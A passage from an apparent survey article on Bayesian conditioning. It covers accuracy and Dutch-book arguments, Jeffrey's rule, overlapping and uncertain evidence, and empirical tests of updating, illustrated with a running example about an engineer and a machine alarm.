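Jeffrey Dunn replies that the detective really is less accurate, because her credence in falsehoods is now concentrated on one man. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, disputes that her evidence was neutral between Tom and Dick. The evidence multiplied both credences by the same factor, but it raised Tom's by about 0.11 and Dick's by about 0.32. Park proves that squared error satisfies a similar principle stated in terms of differences, by which accuracy never falls if the credence in the truth rises by at least as much as the credence in each falsehood. Schwarz (2021) argues that the cases where conditioning reduces accuracy resemble sceptical scenarios and deserve a low prior, so conditioning never makes people less accurate if the world is roughly as they should expect.

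The engineer's example suggests that Elimination is less obvious than it seems in the detective's. Suppose the engineer's machine is faulty and the alarm stays silent. The silence rules out the two states with an alarm and leaves her credences in the other two in the ratio of 1 to 3, so Elimination requires that she has become more accurate about the four states. But her credence that the machine is faulty has fallen from 0.4 to 0.25, even though it is faulty. Lewis and Fallis set aside misleading evidence, such as five heads in a row from a fair coin. Yet if each hypothesis also specifies what the evidence will be, conditioning on true evidence always removes only false hypotheses and keeps the rest in proportion, even when the evidence is misleading.

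### Plans that allow several responses

All these arguments assume that a plan assigns exactly one posterior to each possible piece of evidence. Pettigrew asks why it should, given that people are free to choose their priors. In his example, Condi, a meteorologist, knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns and is about to learn whether the town is in Florida. Her plan allows two posteriors for each answer.

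| | Panama City, Florida | Pensacola, Florida | Mobile, Alabama | Biloxi, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| If Florida | 70% or 80% | 30% or 20% | 0 | 0 |
| If elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 70% or 80% | 30% or 20% |

Conditioning would give 75% and 25% in both cases, which her plan doesn't permit. But no bookmaker can be sure of taking her money, because her prior is a weighted average of the four permitted posteriors (with weights 0.4 for each Florida response and 0.1 for each of the others). The betting argument therefore puts very little constraint on what a person actually does. Any posterior that gives the evidence probability 1 could be a response that some safe plan permits. The engineer's 0.7, for instance, fits a plan that allows either 0.7 or 0.3 after an alarm.

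The other three arguments prove different things depending on how we score a plan like Condi's. One way is to average over the permitted responses in each state, weighting them by their chances if a chance process picks between them. Under this method, conditioning beats every other plan on practical value, expected accuracy and dominance. Condi's expected squared error over the four towns is 0.375 if she conditions and 0.380 if she follows her plan, because each permitted response differs from conditioning by five percentage points.

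The other way is to count her response as part of the state, and to accept a plan if some extension of her prior to her own responses makes the plan look best. Condi's plan passes this test. Suppose she thinks that when she goes to 80% after "Florida", the hurricane has hit Panama City 80% of the time, and that when she goes to 70%, it has 70% of the time. Her hunches are then informative, and she expects an error of 0.370, lower than if she conditioned on "Florida" alone. When plans are scored this way, the arguments from practical value and expected accuracy prove no more than the betting argument. The dominance argument proves even less, since it fails to rule out some plans that a bookmaker could exploit.

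Pettigrew thinks that averaging is reasonable but sees no argument that it is compulsory, so he doesn't fully defend conditioning here. His second test, however, seems too easy to pass. If Condi would choose between 70% and 80% on a whim, she presumably doesn't think that her whims are correlated with hurricanes. Someone else could think so, but that is a poor reason to approve her plan. The test is more plausible for a person who has no opinion about how her responses relate to the truth.

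### Trusting the prior after the alarm

The argument so far covers only the morning, when the engineer can compare plans using her current credences. To extend it to her actual credence in the afternoon, a defender could add that people should always carry out their plans, but Pettigrew rejects that requirement. The defender could instead require her to use the morning expectation again once the alarm has sounded. Pettigrew and Briggs doubt that she has to. By then the morning credences are flawed, since they assign 0.6 to the alarm sounding when she knows it has sounded, and it isn't clear why she should rely on them.

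Following their advice in full can even lead Condi away from conditioning. Suppose she has learned that the hurricane hit Florida. Among the credences that are certain of Florida, she looks for those with the lowest expected squared error, calculated with her whole prior. She should then add ten percentage points to her credence in each Florida town, which gives 70% and 30%, whereas conditioning gives 75% and 25%. According to Rooyakkers (2024), in *All About Actual Accuracy-Dominance*, only one continuous, additive and strictly proper accuracy measure leads to conditioning in this set-up.

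Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew had avoided this problem in 2010 by dropping the states that the evidence rules out and summing prior-weighted accuracy over the rest, which yields conditioning. Dmitri Gallow objected in 2019 that this sum isn't an expectation, so ordinary decision theory gives no reason to maximise it. He proposed that learning changes what a person should value. After the alarm sounds, the engineer has no reason to care how accurate her credences would have been if it had stayed silent, so every credence gets the same fixed score in the states where it is silent. If she then maximises expected accuracy using her old prior, she conditions.

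Gallow's argument still uses the old prior to judge the new credences. Rooyakkers avoids this by applying dominance to the credences a person actually has at the two times, with no plan involved. The morning credences count in every state, but the afternoon credences count only in states compatible with the evidence, on the premise that someone who has the evidence shouldn't judge herself by possibilities it excludes. Rooyakkers proves that another pair beats hers in every state, by some legitimate measure, exactly when her afternoon credences don't result from conditioning her morning ones. The rival pair in the engineer's table also beats the engineer's own pair under this scoring. Its totals after an alarm are unchanged, and in the two silent states, where only the morning credences now count, its error is 1.066 against her 1.080 and 0.666 against her 0.680.

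The same premises cover forgetting. If a person loses exactly the evidence E, her earlier credences should equal her later ones conditioned on E. Rooyakkers says that anyone who accepts the argument about learning must also accept this one. This is an advantage over the betting arguments, which implied that the woman who had forgotten her spaghetti was irrational just for forgetting it.

The premise about which states count has to treat the morning credences differently from the later ones. If it excluded the silent states for the morning credences too, the engineer would do better by being certain of the alarm before it sounded, and the argument would imply that she was at fault for not knowing the future. Rooyakkers judges each set of credences by the evidence the engineer had when she held them, which is a sensible way to assess a record.

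It is less clear that this argument gives her advice. Pettigrew and Briggs compare a man who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes his mind, and sells them to a friend in the afternoon for slightly less. He would certainly have had more money if he had done neither, but changing his mind was not irrational. The engineer at 0.7 is in a similar position. The rival pair beats hers only by replacing her morning credences as well, and by the afternoon she can't change those. If she moves from 0.7 to 0.5 now, she will be more accurate if the machine is working and less accurate if it is faulty.

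## Uncertain, unforeseen and overlapping evidence, from 1965 to the present

The arguments for conditioning assume ideal evidence, but real evidence is often not ideal. The engineer may hear something through ear protectors that might be the alarm, see a warning light that nobody told her about, or learn one truth when she could have learned another. In such cases conditioning may not determine what she should believe, or a bookmaker may be able to exploit her if she conditions.

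### A muffled sound

Suppose a muffled sound moves the engineer's credence in an alarm from 0.6 to 0.8. She can't condition on the alarm, because she isn't certain of it. Richard Jeffrey proposed in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) that she should average the credences she would have had with certainty, using her new credences as weights:

Q(H) = Q(E) × P(H|E) + Q(not E) × P(H|not E).

Her credence in a fault becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. With more possibilities, the formula has one term for each. If one of them becomes certain, the rule reduces to conditioning.

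A defender of conditioning might answer that a person is at least certain of having heard a sound of exactly this kind, and should condition on that. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, replies with an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener knows that the actor on a record is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each a credence of about 0.5. When the record starts, her credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Definite features of the voice caused the change, but she can't describe them and wouldn't recognise the right description if somebody else wrote it out. Jeffrey writes that "the senses are not telegraph lines", and he doesn't think it irrational to be unable to put a voice into words.

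The rule depends on rigidity, which here means that the engineer's credence in a fault must stay at 0.5 given an alarm and at 0.25 given silence. Jeffrey shows that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the formula. It is plausible if the sound is evidence about the fault only because it is evidence about the alarm, but not if she also heard something grinding.

Jonathan Weisberg found a subtler difficulty with Jeffrey's rule. Suppose a radio next door sometimes makes a similar sound, and the engineer thinks that whether it is on has nothing to do with the alarm. The rule keeps the two independent, so after the muffled sound her credence in an alarm is 0.8 even supposing the radio is on. If she then learns that it is on, she should become less sure of the alarm, but the rule keeps her credence at 0.8.

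J. Dmitri Gallow proposed a rule in 2014 that avoids this. If the radio is off, the sound shows that the alarm is ringing, and if the radio is on, the sound is no evidence about the alarm. Suppose she thinks the radio is equally likely to be on or off. Her credence in an alarm is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, as before, but it returns to 0.6 if she finds the radio on. But the rule leaves her credence that the radio is on at 0.5 whatever she hears. If alarms were one-in-a-million events, a sound like this should make her nearly certain that the radio was on. Gallow later acknowledged this problem.

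### Sound first or glimpse first

With Jeffrey's rule, the order of the evidence can matter. Suppose the muffled sound takes the engineer's credence in an alarm to 0.8, and a glimpse of the machine shaking takes her credence in a fault to 0.6. If the sound comes first, she ends at 0.6 for a fault and about 0.82 for an alarm. If the glimpse comes first, she ends at about 0.64 for a fault and 0.8 for an alarm. Several critics considered this a fatal flaw in the rule, because the same two experiences should lead to the same credences in either order.

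Marc Lange replied that the two orders do not involve the same experiences, and Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, agree. When the sound comes first, it raises her credence in an alarm from 0.6 to 0.8, which multiplies her odds by 8/3, or about 2.67. When the glimpse comes first, it has already raised that credence to 0.65, so a sound that takes it to 0.8 multiplies her odds by only about 2.15 and must have been less convincing. If the sound and the glimpse each multiply the relevant odds by a fixed factor, she ends with the same credences in either order.

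This answers the objection, but it also shows how little the rule does. The figure of 0.8 already combines what she heard with what she thought beforehand, and the rule gives her no way to check whether she combined them well.

### Who needs Jeffrey's rule

In 1987 Brian Skyrms gave a betting argument for the rule, in which someone tells the engineer after the muffled sound whether the alarm really rang. Suppose her credence in a fault given an alarm is 0.5 in the morning, and the sound moves it to 0.6. That morning a bookmaker buys from her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the machine is faulty, with a refund if the alarm is silent. If she later learns that the alarm rang, she conditions and buys the ticket back for 60 cents. She loses 10 cents after an alarm and breaks even otherwise. Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the argument needs a further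 premise, because it has to apply to someone who will never find out whether the alarm rang.

Lewis thought that Jeffrey's rule suits only fallible people, because the superhuman subject of his betting argument has no reason to hedge against mistaking the evidence. Every actual person can make such mistakes, so Lewis in effect concedes most real cases to Jeffrey.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew ask which credences the engineer should adopt if her credence in an alarm has to be 0.8 and she wants to minimize expected squared error, calculated with her prior. Jeffrey's rule multiplies her credences in the two alarm states by the same factor. Their rule instead adds the same amount to each of them and subtracts the same amount from her credence in each silent state. If that would make a credence negative, their rule sets it to zero and adjusts the others.

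| State | Prior | Jeffrey's rule | Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, alarm | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Working, alarm | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Faulty, silence | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Working, silence | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Credence in a fault | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Expected squared error | | 0.765 | 0.760 |

Under their rule, her credence in a fault does not change when she hears a sound that makes an alarm more probable. The rule also makes her certain that the machine is working if the alarm is silent, although a muffled sound gave her no reason to think so. Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2012 that the rule is irrational and that squared error is therefore the wrong measure. If she instead minimises the expected negative logarithm of her credence in the true state, she gets Jeffrey's rule. Greaves and Wallace's proof for conditioning works with every strictly proper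 measure, but the accuracy argument is weaker here because two such measures lead to different rules.

Adding rigidity to Leitgeb and Pettigrew's constraints gives Jeffrey's rule from the same aim. They see no general argument for or against adding it, and they don't claim that their rule is valid and Jeffrey's isn't. But they count it as an advantage of their rule that it can raise a credence from zero, which Jeffrey's can't.

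### Evidence that had no chance of happening

Conditioning on evidence with a prior of zero would mean dividing by zero, and any exact measurement raises this problem. Suppose the alarm sounds when a gauge inside it reads above 0.5, and the engineer can read the gauge directly. If the machine is working, every reading between 0 and 1 is equally probable. If it is faulty, the probability density at reading x is 2x, so high readings are more probable. The chance of a reading above 0.5 is then 0.5 for a working machine and 0.75 for a faulty one, as before. But the chance that the gauge shows exactly 0.75, to infinitely many decimals, is zero.

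The natural response is to use densities in place of probabilities. Her credence in a fault after reading x would be

(0.4 × 2x)/(0.4 × 2x + 0.6),

which is 0.5 when x is 0.75. Andrei Kolmogorov's definition of conditional probability, from 1933, explains why this is a sensible answer. He required the posteriors to add up correctly over every range of readings. For readings above 0.5, the average posterior has to be 0.5, because that average times 0.60, the probability of the range, must equal 0.30, her credence in "faulty and above 0.5". Michael Rescorla turned the definition into an updating rule. He proved in 2018 that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss to someone who plans to depart from it and can't do so to someone who follows it.

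The rule constrains her whole plan more than it constrains any single response. Changing her posterior for one exact reading doesn't affect any average, so Kolmogorov's condition allows her to move to 0.9 when the reading is exactly 0.75 and follow the formula everywhere else.

The answer can also depend on what else she might have learned. Suppose someone picks a point on a globe at random, and she learns that it lies on a particular circle through both poles. How confident should she be that it is within 30 degrees of the equator? If she learned this from the point's longitude, the answer is 1/2, because a thin strip between neighbouring meridians is widest at the equator. If she learned it from the point's distance to the circle, which was zero, the answer is 1/3, because a thin band around the circle has the same width everywhere. Mathematicians call this the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.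 Kolmogorov's definition handles it by giving a posterior only relative to a set of possible evidence.

An alarm that plays a tune is a harder case. The engineer gave this a credence of zero because she thought it couldn't happen. In Savage's theory the event is null, so we can't infer from her morning preferences what she should think when she hears a tune. Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel showed in 1991 how weaker axioms can supply the missing preferences. A person ranks acts by her main prior and uses a second prior to break ties. If the engineer would rather have a dollar after "tune and faulty" than after "tune and working", other things being equal, she thinks "faulty" is more probable than "working" given a tune. Pietro Ortoleva's model lets a person replace her prior altogether after a surprise.

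### A hypothesis nobody had thought of

The engineer can describe a singing alarm in advance, but sometimes a person's list of possibilities is too short. Gallow states the usual assumption that she never recognises a new possibility or forms an opinion about a new proposition. Lewis conceded that someone who notices a hypothesis she had overlooked may change her credences in some way other than by conditioning. His betting argument doesn't apply to her, because she can't plan a response to a hypothesis she hasn't thought of, and a bookmaker who has thought of it is exploiting knowledge she lacks.

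The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism. In their model, a state assigns one known consequence to each known act. If the engineer can run the machine or service it, and either act can lead to a good batch or a ruined one, there are four states. If she discovers that a fire is also possible, there are nine. If she instead discovers a third act, there are eight, because each old state splits in two. Karni and Vierø's central axioms require her preferences among acts, given the old possibilities, to stay the same after the discovery, so the ratios between her old credences also stay the same.

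Suppose she thought that the machine was either faulty (0.4) or working (0.6), and a colleague points out that an unstable power supply could leave it in neither condition. If she gives this a credence of 0.1, the others shrink to 0.36 and 0.54, still in the ratio of 2 to 3. This reverses conditioning, which removes states and scales up the rest. If she later rules out the power supply, conditioning returns her credences to 0.4 and 0.6. The theory doesn't determine her credence in the new possibility, which an observer can find out only from her choices after the discovery.

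The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new hypothesis can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In their example, a man's partner has told him that she is working late, but he sees her go into his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him, which hadn't occurred to him. He now reasonably thinks an affair less probable, relative to friendship, than before.

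A defender of the rule can reply that the man's old hypotheses tacitly excluded a party. Suppose he gave an affair 0.8 and friendship 0.2, and now gives the party 0.5. An affair falls to 0.4 and friendship without a party to 0.1, still in the ratio of 4 to 1. But since the party implies friendship, his credence in friendship as a whole is now 0.6. The reply saves the rule, but the rule no longer constrains his credence in friendship, the proposition he had an opinion about. To use the rule, he has to decide which of his old hypotheses the new one falls under, and his preferences before the suggestion don't settle that.

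### Three doors

In the three-door game, also known as the Monty Hall problem, a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens one of the other two doors and shows that it is empty. If the prize is behind door 1, he tosses a fair coin to decide which door to open.

If the host opens door 3, the player learns that the prize is not behind it, and conditioning on this raises her credence that the prize is behind door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. Conditioning would have raised it to 1/2 in the same way if he had opened door 2. She and a bookmaker can therefore both foresee the rise before the host opens a door. The bookmaker buys from her, for a third of a dollar, a ticket that pays $1 if the prize is behind door 1. After the host has opened a door, the bookmaker sells the ticket back to her for half a dollar. She loses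 a sixth of a dollar wherever the prize is.

The mistake is easy to find, because she learned more than that door 3 was empty. She learned that the host opened it.

| Prize | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Door 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The contestant's credence that the prize is behind door 1, given that the host opened door 3, is (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, so it doesn't change, and she should switch to door 2. The propositions "he opened door 2" and "he opened door 3" form a partition, but "not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" don't, because both are true if the prize is behind door 1.

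The right answer depends on how the host behaves. If he always opens door 3 when he can, the contestant's credence in door 1 should be 1/2 after he opens door 3 and zero after he opens door 2. He opens door 3 two times in three, so her credence still averages 1/3. In Yablo's two-coin case, what "at least one head" supports also depends on how the observer learned it.

### Gallow's theorem

Gallow proves that the problem is general. Take a group of propositions that a person might learn and that can all be true together, and make it as large as possible, so that nothing else she might learn could be true along with all of them. Suppose she is uncertain whether they are all true, given that at least one is true and everything else she might learn is false. A bookmaker can then exploit her conditioning so that she risks losing money with no chance of gaining any. If every proposition in the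 group would, when learned, raise her credence that they are all true, as in the three-door game, she is certain to lose money.

The theorem also covers people who might learn nothing. Suppose the engineer will either learn that the alarm rang or learn nothing, and that if she learns nothing she keeps her credence of 0.6 that it rang. For 60 cents, she sells a bookmaker a ticket that pays $1 if the alarm rang. If she learns that it rang, she buys the ticket back for $1 and loses 40 cents. If she learns nothing, she buys it back for 60 cents and breaks even. The remedy is to count hearing nothing as evidence, which requires her to notice that she has heard nothing.

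Some plans for overlapping evidence are safe. In the three-door game, one safe plan gives the contestant's door probability 1/3 whichever door the host opens. Another gives it 1/2 if he opens door 3 and zero if he opens door 2. These plans, and all those in between, correspond to different views about how the host chooses when he could open either door.

Gallow uses an experiment with three participants to argue that the betting argument can't support conditioning as people usually understand it. An object in a closed room is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and each participant thinks these equally likely. Ann knows that she will learn its colour, and Cara that she will learn its shape. Beth knows only that she will learn either that it is green or that it is a sphere. The betting argument requires Ann to raise her probability for a green sphere to 1/2 if she learns that the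 object is green, and Cara to do the same if she learns that it is a sphere. Beth has the same prior and will get one of these same two pieces of evidence, but if she responds as they do, her probability will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever she gets, and a bookmaker can profit from her.

So if Beth's situation is possible, either the right response to evidence depends on what else she might have learned, or being open to a sure loss isn't irrational. Matthias Hild, Aaron Bronfman and Miriam Schoenfield accept the first option and limit conditioning to evidence that forms a partition. Christensen accepts the second, as his comparison with the disagreeing couple suggests. Someone who wants to keep both conditioning and the betting argument has to deny that anyone can be in Beth's position.

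### Can a person fail to know what she has learned?

The denial seems reasonable at first, because Beth will notice whether she is looking at the object or touching it, just as the player notices which door the host opens. In general, if a person's total evidence always includes the fact that it is her total evidence, the possible pieces of evidence can't overlap. Lewis ruled out overlap by supposing that evidence specifies the whole course of a person's experience in full detail. Gallow finds that implausible, because somebody who looks up at the night sky may learn that Orion is visible without learning that 1,157 stars are in view. If she became certain of that number without counting, she would be irrational even if it happened to be right.

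The philosopher Timothy Williamson gave the best-known argument that people can be unsure what their evidence is. In his example, someone glimpses a distant clock with one hand and no markings. Suppose when the hand is at position 20 she learns only that it is between 19 and 21, and when it is at 21 she learns only that it is between 20 and 22. If she knew how her eyesight worked and could also tell exactly what she had learned, she could work out that the hand was at 20. But she can't learn that from a glimpse. Williamson concludes that she doesn't know exactly what she has learned. Robert Stalnaker and Bernhard Salow prefer to deny that she knows that much about the limits of her eyesight.

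Salow uses the three doors to argue against Williamson's side. A man would like to believe that he is popular, but gives this a credence of 1/3. He asks a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under cup 2 if he is popular, and otherwise to toss a coin to choose between cup 1 and cup 3. The friend then shows him an empty cup, either cup 1 or cup 3. If his evidence is only that this cup is empty, conditioning raises his credence that he is popular to 1/2. He can repeat the exercise and reach 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, whether or not he is popular. Salow takes this to show that a person must always be able to tell what his evidence is. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, agrees that no rational person could inquire in this way but thinks that conditioning is at fault.

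The dispute also affects Reflection. Van Fraassen held that conditioning and Reflection each imply the other. Weisberg argued in 2007 that neither implies the other, because the derivations assume that a person knows what she has learned and what her new credences are. The man with the cups, for example, always conditions, but he violates Reflection each time because he knows that his credence is about to go up.

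### Conditioning on having learned

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not Maximize Expected Accuracy*, finds the plan with the highest expected accuracy when pieces of evidence may overlap. On learning E, a person should condition on the proposition that she learned E, not on E itself. Hild had proposed the same rule in 1998. Schoenfield's proof corrects one step in Greaves and Wallace's, which sums errors over the states in which each piece of evidence is true. If the pieces overlap, that sum counts some states more than once. Summing over the states in which she *learns* each piece counts every state once, because she learns exactly one piece in each state.

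In the three-door game, suppose the player picks door 1 and plans to condition on whichever she learns, "not behind door 2" or "not behind door 3". She will give 1/2 to each closed door, and her total squared error will be 0.5 wherever the prize is. If she plans to condition instead on the fact that she learned it, she will give 1/3 to door 1 and 2/3 to the other closed door. Her error will be 8/9 if the prize is behind door 1 and 2/9 if it isn't, so her expected error is 1/3 × 8/9 + 2/3 × 2/9 = 4/9, or about 0.44.

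The result assumes that she will carry out the plan without error. But someone who can't always tell what she has learned may make a mistake and become certain that she has learned something she hasn't. Schoenfield accepts that much of the accuracy programme is committed to there being a class of propositions that rational people are certain of exactly when they are true. Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, treats this commitment as a serious problem, because it leaves a rational person little room to doubt what her evidence is.

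Nilanjan Das reaches a similar conclusion about bets in the abstract of a talk (Jowett Society 2018). An agent's plan for updating her credences is safe from a bookmaker if and only if she will be certain exactly what evidence she has, and there is no claim in which she can expect the plan to raise her credence whatever happens. If evidence can concern the outside world, a plan to condition may break either or both of these requirements.

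### Planning for one's own mistakes

Gallow's alternative lets a person take her own errors into account. He compares her to someone in a room with four buttons and a television screen, which stands for experience. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and she tries to press the matching button, but her hands shake, so she sometimes presses a neighbouring one without noticing. She has to decide in advance how each button should change her credences.

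Schoenfield's rule would have button 2 make her certain that the screen showed 2, which leaves her certain of a falsehood whenever her hand slips. Gallow argues that she can choose only which button to aim for and what each one does, not which one she hits. He finds the most accurate plan under that limit. When she responds as if to evidence e, her new credence in H should be

Q(H) = Σ_f P(H | experience showed f) × P(experience showed f | she responds as if to e).

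In his example, she thinks the four numbers are equally likely and expects to hit the right button 80% of the time and each neighbour 10% of the time. If she presses button 2, she should then be 80% confident that the screen showed 2, and 10% confident in each of 1 and 3. If she is certain that she won't slip, the rule agrees with Schoenfield's. The rule always satisfies Reflection, so the man with the cups can't use it to inflate his opinion of himself.

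The formula has the same form as Jeffrey's rule, but the weights are now calculated. Suppose the engineer, with her ear protectors on, responds as if to an alarm on 80% of the occasions when it rings and on 30% of those when it doesn't, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the machine. When she responds as if to an alarm, her credence that it rang is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.12) = 0.8, so her credence in a fault should be 0.45. When she responds as if to silence, her credence that it rang is 0.3, and her credence in a fault should be 0.325. She responds as if to an alarm 60% of the time, and 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.325 gives back her prior credence in a fault, 0.4. Unlike Jeffrey's listener, the engineer has to know her own error rates.

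Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, also start from the thought that people don't reliably carry out their plans about what to believe. Someone who plans to be certain of every truth will end up certain of some falsehoods. On their account, a fact can play the classical role of evidence only if a person's beliefs track it perfectly, and the usual accuracy argument then supports planning to condition on it. Sometimes there is no such fact, and the best plan has to allow for error throughout. Schwarz credits them with proving that their models are optimal, which he hadn't done for his own. In his model, each state of a person's senses makes her certain of an "imaginary" proposition, whose only role is to fix the weights in Jeffrey's rule.

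He also notes that the most accurate response would be to become certain of every truth, so an accuracy argument has to restrict the plans a person can choose from. Most of the disagreement is about that restriction. Hild and Schoenfield let her response depend on exactly what she has learned, while Gallow lets it depend only on what she can detect and control. Schwarz agrees that a person should condition on having her evidence if her beliefs are perfectly sensitive to it, but the case of the clock suggests that they often aren't.

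### A bad plan and a good disposition

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that conditioning is a bad plan but a good disposition. People make plans in order to carry them out, so it is natural to judge a plan by how things would go if somebody carried it out. A person carries out the plan for E only if she learns E, so she should ask how probable H is given that she learns E, which is already Schoenfield's rule. She also carries it out only if she comes to have the planned credence, so she should take that as given too.

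Horowitz shows where this leads by imagining that she is choosing a pet from a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. She has an uncanny ability to make her choice match what her friend believes, and if he has no opinion, she will toss a coin. When the friend learns that the pet is a salamander, the rational response seems to be a credence of 0.5 that it is red. But if he plans to become certain that it is red, she will buy the red one and he will be perfectly accurate, so the irrational plan has the better result.

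Horowitz adds that people could also judge a plan by assuming it is the rational one, and would then conclude that they should ignore any evidence that it isn't. She thinks the fault lies in this way of judging plans, not in the intuitive response to the pet, so someone who wants a version of conditioning that applies at a single moment should look to dispositions.

The standard proofs exclude the strange case of the salamander by assuming that a person's credence in a proposition doesn't affect whether it is true. But this assumption can fail in ordinary cases too. An engineer who becomes confident in the afternoon that her machine is faulty will have it serviced, and as a result it may be working by the evening.

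## What people's choices show about updating, 2002 to 2026

Whether people update as these arguments recommend is a separate question, which an observer might hope to answer from the engineer's choices. Suppose her choices imply a credence in a fault of 0.4 in the morning and 0.7 after an alarm. If he also knows that she gave an alarm a 0.75 chance from a faulty machine and a 0.5 chance from a working one, he can conclude that she didn't condition, because conditioning would have raised her credence only to 0.5. But could he conclude this from her credences in a fault alone?

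### What a few credences rule out

The observer may also find out that she would have moved to 0.25 after silence. This still doesn't show that she failed to condition. She may just have had an unusual opinion of the alarm. If she thought in the morning that it would sound with probability 7/12 on a faulty machine and 1/6 on a working one, she expected an alarm one time in three, and conditioning gives exactly 0.7 and 0.25.

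Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that whenever the prior lies strictly inside the range that the possible posteriors span, some reading of the signals makes those posteriors fit Bayes' rule. Laboratory experiments therefore test how participants update together with how they understand the experiment. Shmaya and Yariv conclude that "anything goes" unless the set-up restricts what participants can believe about the signals, so even behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness can fit Bayes' rule.

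A move to 0.7 after an alarm and 0.5 after silence seems harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating, since both are above the engineer's starting credence of 0.4. But Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, lets people expect signals that never arrive, and then even this pattern can fit. Suppose the engineer believes that half the time the machine will play an all-clear chime, which would lower her credence to 0.18. The other half of the time, she expects an alarm or silence in the ratio 3 to 2, so her credence will average 0.62. Her overall expected credence is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.4, which matches her starting credence. The machine has no chime, so the observer only sees her credence go up.

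*Misspecified Bayesianism*, a later version of the paper, tests whether the prior contains a "grain" of the average posterior, meaning that the prior is a mixture of that average and some other distribution. This rules out almost nothing when there are finitely many states and the prior gives each of them some credence. It rules out more for quantities without an upper limit, such as the size of a financial loss, where it excludes people whose posteriors give extreme values far more weight than their prior did.

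The observer needs to know what the engineer expects of the signals. Under Ghirardato's 2002 theorem, the observer can infer this from how she ranks bets on the machine and the alarm together. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser use forecasts instead, asking a person how likely she thinks each of her own later credences is. If the engineer gives probability 0.6 to ending up with a credence of 0.7 and probability 0.4 to ending up with 0.25, her forecast averages 0.52, which no view of the alarm can reconcile with a prior of 0.4. If she gives 0.7 a probability of one third and 0.25 the rest, her forecast averages 0.4, so she passes the test and disagrees only with the manufacturer's figures.

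### The right rule with the wrong chances

Passing the test doesn't protect her from losing money. Catonini and Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, prove that someone who conditions on mistaken chances can avoid a sure loss and still lose on average in every state. Suppose the manufacturer's figures of 0.75 and 0.5 are correct, but the engineer uses 7/12 and 1/6, and a bookmaker trades with her at prices she considers fair.

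| | Machine faulty | Machine working |
|---|---|---|
| Morning: she sells a $60 ticket on a fault for $24 | −$36 | +$24 |
| After an alarm: she buys a $100 ticket on a fault for $70 | +$30 | −$70 |
| True chance of an alarm | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Average total | −$13.50 | −$11 |

If the machine is working and the alarm stays silent, she keeps the $24, so she doesn't face the sure loss in Lewis's argument. But a large group of engineers with the same false belief about how the evidence arises would almost certainly lose money overall, whatever the condition of the machines, even if they all updated by conditioning.

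Overreacting to evidence is also much more dangerous than underreacting. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) shows that an opponent can make a person's expected loss as large as he likes if some signal takes her outside the range of the correct posteriors, which for the engineer runs from 0.25 to 0.5. Even if he can't hear the alarm, he can offer her unlimited tickets at 60 cents each that pay $1 if there is a fault. If the alarm raises her probability of a fault to 0.7, she buys them after an alarm, when they are worth 50 cents, and ignores them after silence.

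Someone who reacts too little is harder to exploit in this way. If she moves only to 0.45 after an alarm and the opponent offers 46 cents for a ticket, she will sell him one worth 50. But she will also sell at that price after silence, when the ticket is worth 25 cents, and she comes out ahead overall.

### Theories of how people depart from the rule

Larry Epstein, Jawwad Noor and Alvaro Sandroni (2008) asked which choices would reveal a particular kind of departure from conditioning, and connected it with a preference for commitment. Suppose the engineer who moves to 0.7 foresees that after an alarm she will take a ticket on a fault instead of the 60 cents she had planned to take. She may then pay to have the ticket removed from her later choices. Someone who expects to condition has no such reason to remove an option.

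In their theory, a signal makes a person revise her prior retroactively, and her choice is a compromise between the old view and the new one. A cautious person might end up halfway between her prior and the posterior from conditioning, which for the engineer is 0.45 after an alarm.

In Pietro Ortoleva's theory, people condition on evidence until something sufficiently improbable happens. Suppose the engineer's threshold is 0.05. By her prior, seven alarms in a row have a probability of about 0.058, so she conditions and becomes 92% confident of a fault. Eight in a row have a probability of about 0.042, so she instead chooses the prior that now looks best, which may be one on which the sensor is stuck. An observer would see her abandon her plans only after surprising evidence.

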